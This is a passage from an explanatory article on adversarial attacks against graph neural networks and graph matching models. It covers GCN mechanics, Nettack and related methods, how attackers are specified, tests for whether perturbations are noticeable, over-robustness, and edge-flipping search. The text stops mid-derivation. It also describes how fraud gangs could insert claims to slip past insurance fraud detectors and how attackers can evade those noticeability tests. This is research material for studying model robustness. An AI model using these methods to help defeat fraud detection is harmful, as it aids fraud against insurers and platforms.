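# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks and graph matching models

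## Graph neural networks, graph matching and adversarial examples

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input, meaning a set of items and the links between them. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including recommendation, drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection. A graph matching model finds which items in one graph correspond to which items in another, such as which accounts on two social networks belong to the same person. Both kinds of model can make mistakes after an adversarial attack, which is a small, deliberate change to a graph, such as adding a few false links or invented accounts. Researchers took the idea and much of the method from earlier work on images.

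### Graphs and the Cora dataset

Take four scientific papers. Paper 1 cites paper 2, paper 3 cites paper 1, and paper 4 cites paper 3. Each paper is a node and each citation is an edge. Leaving aside who cited whom, the graph is a chain that runs 2–1–3–4. The adjacency matrix $A$ records it as a table with one row and one column per node, and a 1 wherever two papers share an edge:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

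Every node also has features, a list of numbers that describes it. For a paper, the list often has one number for each word in a fixed vocabulary, which is 1 if the word occurs in the paper and 0 if it does not. These lists are the rows of the feature matrix $X$.

Researchers have tested many attacks on GNNs using Cora, a dataset of 2,708 machine-learning papers with a vocabulary of 1,433 words and 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes, which *Cora readme* (Grimal, 2012) lists as neural networks, rule learning, reinforcement learning, probabilistic methods, theory, genetic algorithms and case-based work. The task is to predict a paper's class from its words and citations.

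Citations help classify papers because papers mostly cite others of the same class, a tendency called homophily. *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation* (2023) reports 10,556 edge entries for the Cora citation graph, with each edge entered once in each direction, and 8,550 of them (81%) join papers of the same class.

Anyone who compares attack results on Cora should check which version of the dataset each experiment used. *Elastic Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists 5,278 edges for the full dataset rather than 5,429, most likely because two papers that cite each other supply two links but only one undirected edge. Its attack experiments use only the largest connected component, the biggest piece in which every paper is reachable from every other, which has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges. Cora-ML is a different dataset, and its reported edge counts also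 vary. *GANI* (2022), which tests on both datasets, gives Cora-ML 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, while *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) lists the same number of papers with 9,386 edges. These differences matter because experimenters often let an attacker change some percentage of the edges. For the full Cora dataset, 5% of 5,278 edges is about 264 changes, but 5% of the 10,556 entries obtained by counting each edge in both directions is about 528.

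### Message passing and the graph convolutional network

Nearly all GNNs work by message passing. The network keeps a list of numbers for each node, its representation, which starts out as the node's features. In each round it collects the representations of the node's neighbours, combines them, and uses the result to update the node. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one pair of equations:

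$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_k\left(h_v^{(k)},\, h_u^{(k)},\, e_{uv}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k+1)} = U_k\left(h_v^{(k)},\, m_v\right)$$

In these equations, $h_v^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $k$ rounds, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ contains any features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The function $M_k$ computes a message from each neighbour $u$, and $U_k$ combines the summed messages $m_v$ with the node's previous representation. The sum does not depend on the order of the neighbours, and the same two functions apply to every node, so one trained model can handle graphs of any size. After two rounds, a node's representation depends on nodes up to two links away.

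The standard simple case is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers, the whole model fits on one line:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $X$ holds the word lists. The trainable weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ turns each paper's 1,433 numbers into 16, the size Kipf and Welling chose for Cora. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces these with a weighted sum of the paper's own numbers and its neighbours', which is the message passing. ReLU sets negative values to zero; without it, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear step. A second multiplication by $\hat{A}$ mixes in the neighbours' numbers again, and $W^{(1)}$ turns the 16 numbers into seven class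 scores. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each row of $Z$ holds these probabilities for one paper, and the class with the largest is the prediction.

$\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. Kipf and Welling first add a 1 in every diagonal position, so that each node counts as its own neighbour and its own features stay in the sum. They then scale each entry by the degrees of the two nodes:

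$$\hat{A}_{vw} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{vw}}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}, \qquad \tilde{A} = A + I$$

where $d_v$ is the number of edges at node $v$, including the one to itself. The scaling stops heavily cited papers from swamping everything around them.

In the chain of four papers, paper 2 has $d_2 = 2$ and paper 1 has $d_1 = 3$. In the first round, paper 2 keeps its own numbers with weight 1/2 and adds paper 1's with weight $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41. Paper 4 is three links away, so its words cannot reach paper 2 in two rounds. Adding a single false citation between papers 2 and 4 raises all the relevant degrees to 3. Paper 2's new representation then gives a weight of 1/3 each to paper 1, paper 4 and its own words, which previously had a weight of 1/2.

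Training adjusts the two weight matrices by gradient descent, taking small steps in the direction that lowers a loss. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, summed over the papers whose labels are used in training. On Cora, Kipf and Welling used the labels of 20 papers per class, 140 in all, together with the words and citations of the entire network. Their GCN classified 81.5% of 1,000 test papers correctly, averaged over 100 runs. When they removed the edges, leaving a plain neural network that used only the words, accuracy fell to 55.1%.

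That gap of 26 points is a reasonable first estimate of how much an attacker could gain from the edges, though it varies considerably between datasets. On Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, the gap is only 7.6 points (79.0% against 71.4%). The benefit of using edges also depends on homophily. Bahi gives the counterexample of fraud detection, where fraudulent accounts connect to legitimate ones for cover, and averaging over neighbours removes the signal that the model should detect. The fraudsters aren't trying to attack a GNN in particular, but their links mislead it through the same mechanism as a deliberate attack.

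Sorting Cora's papers is a node classification task, in which the model assigns a class to each node of a single graph. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, describe the usual setting as transductive, which means that the test nodes are already in the graph during training and only their labels are missing. In graph classification, each example is a whole graph with one label, such as a drug molecule and its function, and the test graphs are new to the model. After message passing, graph classification also needs a readout, which merges all the node representations into one result. This result must not depend on the order in which the atoms are numbered, and a plain sum meets that requirement. Gilmer and colleagues used a readout in the same way to predict 13 properties of small organic molecules, although these properties are numbers rather than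 classes.

### Graph matching

Graph matching needs two graphs and returns pairs of nodes. The answer is a table $S$ with a row for each node of the first graph (the source) and a column for each node of the second (the target), where $S_{i,j} = 1$ means that source node $i$ and target node $j$ stand for the same thing. Each source node gets exactly one partner and no target node serves twice. Among all the tables that obey these rules, the classical approach looks for the one that preserves the most edges. Fey, Lenssen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Graph Matching Consensus*, write the objective as

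$$\max_S \sum_{i,i'} \sum_{j,j'} A^{(s)}_{i,i'}\, A^{(t)}_{j,j'}\, S_{i,j}\, S_{i',j'}$$

A term in this sum equals 1 only if $i$ and $i'$ share an edge in the source, $j$ and $j'$ share an edge in the target, and the matching pairs $i$ with $j$ and $i'$ with $j'$. The sum is therefore twice the number of source edges that the matching maps to target edges. The problem is called quadratic assignment because the unknown $S$ is multiplied by itself.

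Graph matching is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large instance exactly in reasonable time. Rolínek, Swoboda and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Graph Matching via Blackbox Differentiation of Combinatorial Solvers* that some instances with fewer than 100 nodes are already extremely difficult, although good solvers routinely handle sparse computer vision problems with hundreds of nodes. More computing power also does not help when the graphs' structure fits several matchings equally well. For example, if the chain 2–1–3–4 is matched to an identical chain, the correct pairing preserves all three edges, but so does the pairing that reverses the second chain.

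Learned matchers also use the features, and they replace most of the search with comparison. Fey and colleagues run the same GNN over both graphs to compute a representation of each node, then score the similarity of each source node to each target node by the inner product of their representations. An assignment step, often Sinkhorn normalisation, turns these scores into soft correspondences. Sinkhorn normalisation makes the scores positive and rescales rows and columns in turn until each row adds up to 1 and no column adds up to more than 1. The largest entry in a row gives that node's match. Training raises the scores of node pairs already known to correspond.

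Node-by-node comparison can pair a node with a similar node in the wrong part of the target graph, so Fey and colleagues add a second stage. They give each source node a distinct marker, use the current soft matching to transfer the markers to the target graph, and let a second GNN spread them through both graphs. If the neighbourhoods around a candidate pair correspond, the spread markers match. Where the markers differ, a small network revises the pair's score, and the procedure repeats.

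Rolínek and colleagues instead kept the hard optimisation. Their model matches keypoints, marked spots such as a wing tip or a wheel, between two photographs. It turns each photograph's keypoints into a graph, computes a cost for every possible pairing of nodes and of edges, and passes the costs to a conventional solver. Training is difficult because a slight change in the costs usually leaves the solver's answer unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore run the solver a second time on shifted costs and use the difference between the two answers as a substitute gradient.

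Graph matching has uses beyond image keypoints. On social networks, it links the accounts that one person holds on different sites, a task called network alignment. On knowledge graphs, which store facts as typed links between entities, it finds the entries in two databases that describe the same person or place (entity alignment). Analysts also compare programs as graphs whose nodes are blocks of instructions, though they often need only a single similarity score for two pieces of code. In the learned versions of all these tasks, the match depends on representations that a network computes from edges and features, so an attacker who can alter those representations can change the result.

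### Adversarial examples on images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed every input value of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon.

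Their recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

$L$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on image $x$ with true label $y$. FGSM holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower it. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$. To push the image towards a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

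Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small steps matter. If its $n$ weights have average size $m$, then moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With an average weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the score shifts by about 10.5, which is plenty to overturn a decision even though no single pixel has changed visibly. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack with a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

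The linear explanation may not hold for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the FGSM direction and found markedly more non-linearity there than in random directions, which is the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts, although the attack still works.

FGSM takes one step and trusts the gradient at the starting point all the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

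$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any image outside the permitted set to the nearest permitted image. If no pixel may differ from the original by more than $\epsilon$, $\Pi$ clips each pixel to that range. A single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image is equivalent to FGSM.

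In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test for image classifiers. Because PGD can stop at a poor local maximum of the loss, they restarted it from random points inside the permitted set, 100,000 times for each of several images. The final images differed, but their losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Isolated inputs with much higher loss could still exist, they noted, so resistance to PGD is strong evidence of robustness but not proof.

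### From images to graphs

Goodfellow and colleagues published FGSM in 2014, and the GCN followed in 2016 and PGD in 2017. The first attacks on graph models came out in 2018. One was Nettack, by Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, which *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) still includes among its test attacks. Another was RL-S2V, by Dai and colleagues, which learns by trial and error which edges to add or remove. They were motivated by credit scoring, where a fraudster could easily improve a rating based partly on personal connections by connecting to people with good credit. They also noted that image attacks can't simply be reused on graphs, because pixel values are continuous and edges are discrete. The first attack on deep graph matching followed in 2020.

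## Specifying the attacker before the test

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) classifies Nettack as an attack on edges and features by someone with partial knowledge, and RL-S2V as an attack on edges alone by someone who cannot see inside the model. Their success rates are hard to compare because the attackers differ. Before running a test or relying on its result, it helps to write down what the attacker knows and can change.

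Most of the description fits into one formula. The attacker looks for the permitted graph that does the most harm:

$$\max_{(A',X')\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(A,X)} \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\left(f_\theta(A',X')\right)$$

$A$ and $X$ are the original adjacency and feature matrices, $A'$ and $X'$ are the altered ones, and $f_\theta$ is the GNN with weights $\theta$. The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ measures the harm and depends on the attacker's goal. The permitted set $\mathcal{P}(A,X)$ contains every graph the attacker could produce with the available kinds of change and the budget. The timing of the attack determines which data $\theta$ is trained on. The attacker's knowledge does not appear in the formula, but it limits how well the attacker can evaluate the formula.

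### Goal, moment and knowledge

An attacker may want the model to misclassify one particular node or to lower its accuracy overall. A fraudster usually cares about one account, while a saboteur might prefer general damage. For a single target $v$, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the paper that introduced Nettack, use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}} = \max_{c \neq c_{\mathrm{old}}} \ln Z_{v,c} - \ln Z_{v,c_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

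where $Z_{v,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ and $c_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the node's original class. The loss turns positive when some other class overtakes the original one. For overall accuracy, the attacker adds up a loss over many nodes. A backdoor attack has a different goal, to plant a hidden trigger during training that later causes errors on inputs containing it, and *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) belongs to that line of work.

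When an attack targets one node at a time, the result depends on which nodes the tester picks. Zügner and colleagues chose 40 correctly classified nodes: the 10 that the model classified most confidently, the 10 it classified least confidently, and 20 at random. Many later papers copied this. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, object that this procedure can leave out nodes with many edges, which resist attack better because each false edge is a smaller part of their neighbourhood. Their benchmark uses 50 targets, including the 10 nodes with the most edges and the 10 with the fewest.

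The attacker may act after training (evasion) or before it (poisoning):

$$\theta_{\mathrm{evasion}} = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; A, X), \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{poisoning}} = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; A', X')$$

Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate graph requires a new training run. Zügner and colleagues still consider it the realistic case for transductive node classification, because the owner will train on the altered graph. Evasion suits a detector whose weights stay fixed while new accounts or transactions arrive. For small attacks, the choice may matter less than expected. When Ngo and colleagues allowed Nettack one change per target on Cora, a GCN misclassified 29.6% of the targets with its old weights and 33.5% after retraining on the altered graph. Published labels can conflict, so it is safer to check the experiment. *A Separation Principle* lists RL-S2V under both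 evasion and poisoning, but Zügner and colleagues state that the method does not consider poisoning.

Terms for the attacker's knowledge are even less reliable. A white-box attacker has the model's weights. At the other extreme, an attacker can only send queries and observe the answers. An attacker between these extremes has the graph and some labels and trains a surrogate model. Ngo and colleagues call this setting gray-box, but *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) describes nearly the same access as black-box.

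The argument for the white-box setting is that owners already have their model's weights, and a model that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one. *AuditVotes* (2025), which proves robustness rather than testing it, assumes a white-box attacker for this reason. A surrogate gives a better estimate of what an outsider could do, but it does not always produce a weaker attack. Choi and colleagues attacked PC-GNN, a GNN designed to detect fraud, on a graph of Yelp reviews. The attack made PC-GNN misclassify 69.9% of the targets when the surrogate was also a PC-GNN, and 94.2% when it was a plain GCN. The better-matched attacker had found less effective changes, so a low success rate can result from a poor search as well as from a robust model.

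### Permitted changes and budget

An attacker might change edges, change features or add new nodes. Many experiments permit edge changes anywhere in the graph, but few real attackers could make them. Choi and colleagues point out that altering existing structure requires privileged access. A fraudster can open accounts and file claims but cannot delete a link between two strangers. Whether an attacker can add a link depends on the platform, because a friendship usually needs the other person's consent and a product review does not.

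Zügner and colleagues deal with part of this problem by naming a set of attacker nodes. An attack may change only the features of these nodes and the edges that touch at least one of them. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the target is outside the set, as when a fraudster hijacks several accounts to change how the model classifies another. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) goes further and specifies a list of "fragile" edges, the only pairs of nodes whose connection may change. Someone who knows the application can write such a list, which is probably the most direct way to make a test realistic.

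The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes attackers with narrower powers. One kind edits an account's details without changing its connections, and another adds a single fake account beside the one it wants to hide. Unrestricted edge changes are still useful for judging defences, because if no edge change within the budget can alter a prediction, no subset of those changes can either. But a successful unrestricted attack is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could achieve.

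The budget limits the number of changes. Zügner and colleagues add up altered features and altered edges:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_i \left|X_{ui} - X'_{ui}\right| + \sum_{u<v}\left|A_{uv} - A'_{uv}\right| \leq \Delta$$

Under a single budget, adding one word to a paper in a citation graph counts the same as adding one citation, which is convenient but arbitrary. *Exact Verification* uses several budgets, and *AuditVotes* sets separate limits for added and deleted edges. Separate limits make sense wherever one operation is easier than the other.

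A global budget limits changes across the whole graph, often to a percentage of its edges, while a local budget limits changes around one node. On Cora, a 5% global budget allows about 264 changes, which the attacker can place anywhere. The average paper has only about four edges, so the attacker could completely cut off more than 60 average papers. A local budget prevents that concentration, but it has to be very small to leave most of a typical neighbourhood intact.

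### A complete specification for insurance fraud

Choi and colleagues provide enough detail to specify the attacker completely. One of their datasets, LifeIns, comes from an anonymous insurance company. Its nodes are 122,792 medical insurance claims, of which 1,264 are fraudulent, and its edges are relationships that domain experts defined. The attackers are gangs who want to hide their fraudulent claims.

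| Choice | Specification for LifeIns |
|---|---|
| Goal | The detector labels a chosen gang's fraudulent claims as benign |
| Moment | Evasion, with the detector's weights fixed before the new claims arrive |
| Knowledge | The graph, some of the labels and a GCN surrogate, but not the detector's weights |
| Permitted changes | New claims with chosen features and edges; existing claims and the edges between them stay as they are |
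| Limit on features | Each new claim has the average number of non-zero features |
| Budget | At most $\Delta$ new claims and $\eta$ new edges per gang |
| Measure of success | Share of the gangs' claims that the detector misclassifies, with larger gangs counting for more |

The two budgets grow with the gang:

$$\Delta = \max\left(\left\lfloor 0.2\,\min(B, \bar{B}) + 0.5\right\rfloor, 1\right), \qquad \eta = \Delta \cdot \max\left(\left\lfloor \min(d_T,\, 0.5\,\bar{d}) + 0.5 \right\rfloor, 1\right)$$

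$B$ counts the gang's claims and their direct neighbours, and $\bar{B}$ is the average of $B$ over all gangs. $d_T$ is the average number of edges at the gang's claims, and $\bar{d}$ is the average for the whole graph. The minima stop a very large or very well-connected gang from getting an enormous budget. If $B$ is 30, which is no more than $\bar{B}$, and the gang's claims have three edges each, the gang may file six new claims with 18 edges in total.

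Under this specification, the attack raised the misclassification rate of GAGA, another fraud detector, from 15.7% to 27.3%. The rate for CARE-GNN, a third, rose only from 16.4% to 18.6%. Against a plain GCN, with a surrogate of the same type, the rate rose from 27.7% to 99.5%. Someone who read only the GCN result would badly overestimate the danger to an insurer that uses a specialised detector.

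The specification still gives the attacker more freedom than a real gang would have. Edges in LifeIns follow from relationships between claims, so a gang could create an edge only by filing a claim that stood in one of those relationships. The attack chooses edges and features together, but its objective does not require the features to justify the edges.

### What counts as a small change

For images, a limit on the change to each pixel is a crude but usable proxy for whether the picture still shows the same thing. A panda photo altered within this limit still looks like a panda, and anyone can check.

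Graphs have no equivalent of a pixel change too small to see. Zügner and colleagues explain that the smallest possible change to a graph is a whole edge, and that nobody can inspect a large graph by eye. The problem is worse because most nodes have few edges. One added citation is a tiny part of Cora's 5,278 edges, but for a paper with a single citation it is half of the new neighbourhood. Zügner and colleagues therefore required the altered graph to pass two tests as well as stay within the budget.

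The first test compares degree distributions. In many real networks the share of nodes with degree $x$ falls off roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, a power law. Zügner and colleagues fit one power law to the degrees of the original graph, another to those of the altered graph, and a third to both sets combined. With $l$ for the log-likelihood of each fit, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\left[\,l(\text{original}) + l(\text{altered}) - l(\text{combined})\,\right]$$

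$\Lambda$ is near zero when two separate power laws fit no better than one. Nettack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004, whereas the usual cutoff for this kind of test is 3.84. For two independent samples from the same power law, $\Lambda$ has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84 and about a 95% chance of exceeding 0.004. An attacker starts with more room than the 95% figure implies, because the altered graph is a near-copy of the original rather than an independent sample, and a perfect copy gives a $\Lambda$ of exactly zero.

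The second test concerns features. A word that has never appeared alongside a paper's other words would look odd there, even if it is common elsewhere. Zügner and colleagues build a graph of words in which two words share an edge if they have occurred in the same paper. For a paper $u$ with word set $S_u$, they score a candidate word $i$ by

$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}$$

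where $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have occurred together and $d_j$ is the number of different words that have occurred with $j$. This is the probability of reaching $i$ in one random step from one of the paper's own words. The attacker may add the word if its score is more than half of the highest score possible for that paper. Removing a word is always acceptable, since it creates no new combination.

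If a paper has two words, one that has occurred with 4 others and one that has occurred with 100, the highest possible score is $\frac{1}{2}(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{100}) = 0.13$, so the threshold is 0.065. A new word linked only to the rarer word scores 0.125 and passes, while one linked only to the common word scores 0.005 and fails. This is sensible because almost everything co-occurs with a common word. On papers about neural networks, Nettack chose words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian" with the test, and words such as "david" and "accomplished" without it. Both tests remain in use, for example in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025).

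Neither test checks whether connected nodes resemble each other. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) proposes a check on homophily, mainly for attacks that inject nodes, which can lower it noticeably. For each node $u$, one compares its features with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u = \cos\left(X_u,\; \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\right)$$

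An attack is "homophily unnoticeable" if it shifts the distribution of $h_u$ over the graph by no more than a set amount. Some injection attacks pass a homophily check without being designed to. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), the attacker could add only other real users to fake-news graphs and could not alter their features. Every attacked test graph had homophily at least as high as the lowest value in the training graphs, so a filter that rejected graphs below that value would not have detected any of the attacks.

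Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much these checks constrain an attacker who knows about them. They examined two tests on degrees (one of them Nettack's), one on homophily and one on how often a node's neighbours connect to each other. On Cora, they generated four times as many candidate edge changes as the budget allowed and picked the ones that disturbed each measure least. The measures fell by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect. They also found that no measure reached significance at the conventional 5% level until the attacker had changed more than 10% of the edges, twice the 5% budget mentioned above. Nettack's cutoff is far stricter than that level, so this second result doesn't show that a 10% attack would pass Nettack's own rule. The first result is more damaging, because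 it suggests that an attacker can satisfy even a strict rule while losing little of the attack's effect.

Jo and colleagues propose a learned alternative, HidenSeek, which trains a model to score how suspicious each edge looks and measures how well those scores separate false edges from original ones. Their edge scorer beat eleven competitors in 23 of 28 comparisons. HidenSeek is a stricter test for attackers, but it still measures whether somebody could detect the change.

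### When the change alters the right answer

An adversarial example is supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, argue that standard budgets on graphs often allow attacks that change it. If an attacker replaces all of a node's neighbours with members of another class, that class may become the best answer, in which case a model that keeps its old prediction is wrong. They call this over-robustness.

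The degree test offers no protection. An attacker can take an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, both of class 0, and an edge between $u$ and $v$, both of class 1, and replace them with edges from $i$ to $v$ and from $u$ to $j$. Every node keeps its degree, so $\Lambda$ remains zero, but two edges within classes have become two edges across classes. By repeating the swap, the attacker can turn a graph whose edges mostly connect nodes of the same class into one whose edges mostly connect nodes of different classes. Homophily checks are harder to evade, but Gosch and colleagues argue informally that an attacker can get past them in a large graph by linking the target to nodes of the other class whose features resemble its own.

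Gosch and colleagues define over-robustness using a reference classifier $g$, whose output is treated as the correct answer. Suppose the model $f$ and the reference $g$ agree on the original graph. If the attack changes $f$'s prediction but not $g$'s, the altered graph is a true adversarial example. If it changes $g$'s prediction but not $f$'s, the graph is an over-robust example.

Nobody has a perfect reference classifier for Cora, so the experiments use synthetic graphs generated from known probabilities. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%. An average node has about 3.2 edges within its class and 0.8 outside it, much as in Cora. Each node also has 21 features drawn from a normal distribution centred on its class average. A parameter $K$ sets the distance between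 the two class averages in standard deviations, so the features are of little use for identifying the class when $K$ is small and nearly sufficient when $K$ is large. Because the probabilities are known, the Bayes classifier can calculate each node's most likely class exactly, and it serves as $g$.

So few changes are enough because each edge to a node of a given class shifts the log-odds towards that class by about $\ln(0.63/0.15) = 1.4$. At $K = 1$, a node's features add 0.5 towards its true class on average. A node with three edges inside its class and one outside therefore starts with log-odds of about $2 \times 1.4 + 0.5 = 3.3$ in favour of its true class, and three false edges to the other class bring this below zero.

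For each setting, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs, added 1,000 new nodes to each graph, one at a time, and connected each new node to members of the other class. The table shows how often the most likely class changed.

| | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy from features alone | 68.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best possible accuracy from features and edges | 91.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
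| Right answer changed after 1 false edge | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| After 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| After 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| After 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| After the node's degree plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row matters most for existing research because Nettack's experiments used local budgets of a similar size. When edges carry much of the information, an attacker with such a budget can nearly always alter the graph enough to change the correct answer.

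Gosch and colleagues then measured how much of a model's apparent robustness lies beyond that point. For each node, they divided the number of edge changes the model withstood by the node's degree, then averaged the results. They repeated the calculation, this time counting only up to the point where $g$'s output changed, and expressed the difference as a share of the first average. For a GCN at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the node's degree, the share was 30.3%. It dropped to 20.9% when they added label propagation, which spreads the known labels of training nodes along the edges. These figures come from a deliberately weak attack that connects each target to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under Nettack the GCN's share was 11.4%, because a stronger attack leaves less robustness to measure, both before and after $g$'s output changes.

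Robustness alone is a poor objective. A network that ignores edges withstands every edge attack, but at $K = 0.5$ its accuracy is at most 59.0%, compared with 90.3% for the best classifier that uses edges.

The evidence from real graphs is less direct. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues found that a GCN's predictions for papers with one edge typically withstood more than ten edge changes. They conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but they cannot confirm this without a reference classifier. Jo and colleagues' main objection is that the analysis needs a known optimal classifier and is not straightforward to extend to real data. The approach does work on synthetic graphs, where *AHSG* (2024) uses the Bayes classifier to check whether its new attack preserves the correct class. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) avoids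 the problem by testing GNNs on tasks with a computable answer, such as counting the four-node cycles in a graph, so the tester knows the right answer after every change.

A paper's subject depends on its text, and a false citation doesn't change it. A model that keeps its prediction on a tampered copy of Cora may therefore be right about the paper and still count as over-robust. Gosch and colleagues could reasonably reply that a classifier receives only the graph. An untampered graph could be identical to the tampered one, and the other class would be more common among such graphs, so a model that kept its prediction would lose accuracy on untampered data.

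Which view to adopt depends on the application. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a genuine social media account. The account's true class has changed, so a detector that keeps its old prediction will miss the takeover. The insurance gang's claims, by contrast, are still fraudulent however many harmless-looking claims surround them, and the insurer wants the prediction to stay the same. A specification should therefore state what makes a label true, as well as how many edges may change.

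The problem is smaller for someone who only wants to rank models. Gosch and colleagues found that the ranking by ordinary robustness agreed with the ranking that accounts for changes in the correct answer when attacks were strong, but the two could differ significantly when attacks were weak.

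## Searching for discrete changes, and how this differs from attacking images

After specifying the attacker, a tester still has to find the most harmful graph that the specification permits. PGD does this well for images, but searching over graphs is harder for three reasons.

An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change it by a small amount. FGSM changes each pixel of an image only slightly, and over such a short distance the gradient is usually a fair guide to how the loss will change. Flipping an edge (adding or removing it) changes an entry of the adjacency matrix by 1, which is its entire range, so the gradient before the flip can be a poor guide to the loss after it.

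The graph attacker also has many more combinations to choose from. In the usual image attack, every pixel has its own limit, so the attacker can change all of them and only needs to choose a direction for each. A graph attacker has to pick a few entries from a very large set. The largest connected component of Cora has 2,485 nodes, which make 3,086,370 pairs, and there are about $2.3 \times 10^{30}$ ways to flip five of them. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) considers an attacker who may flip only the edges at a single target. On the same graph, that attacker would have 2,484 candidates and still about $7.8 \times 10^{14}$ sets of five.

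Finally, changing one edge can affect many predictions because nodes are linked, whereas altering a photograph affects only that photograph's classification. In a two-layer GCN, flipping an edge changes the degrees of the nodes at both ends, and therefore the weights on their edges. This can alter the prediction for any node within two links of either end. If every node has four edges and the two neighbourhoods don't overlap, that is 34 nodes. A flip that makes one prediction wrong may correct another, and an attack on overall accuracy has to share one budget among all the nodes.

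### How the gradient misjudges a flip

A toy model shows what goes wrong with the gradient. Suppose a node has the value +1, its three neighbours have the values +1, +1 and −1, and the node's score is the mean of all four. The score is 0.5, and the attacker wants to lower it.

To get a gradient, the attacker pretends that an edge can have any weight $t$ between 0 and 1. If a new neighbour of value −1 has weight $t$, the score and its slope are

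$$s(t) = \frac{2 - t}{4 + t}, \qquad s'(t) = -\frac{6}{(4+t)^2}$$

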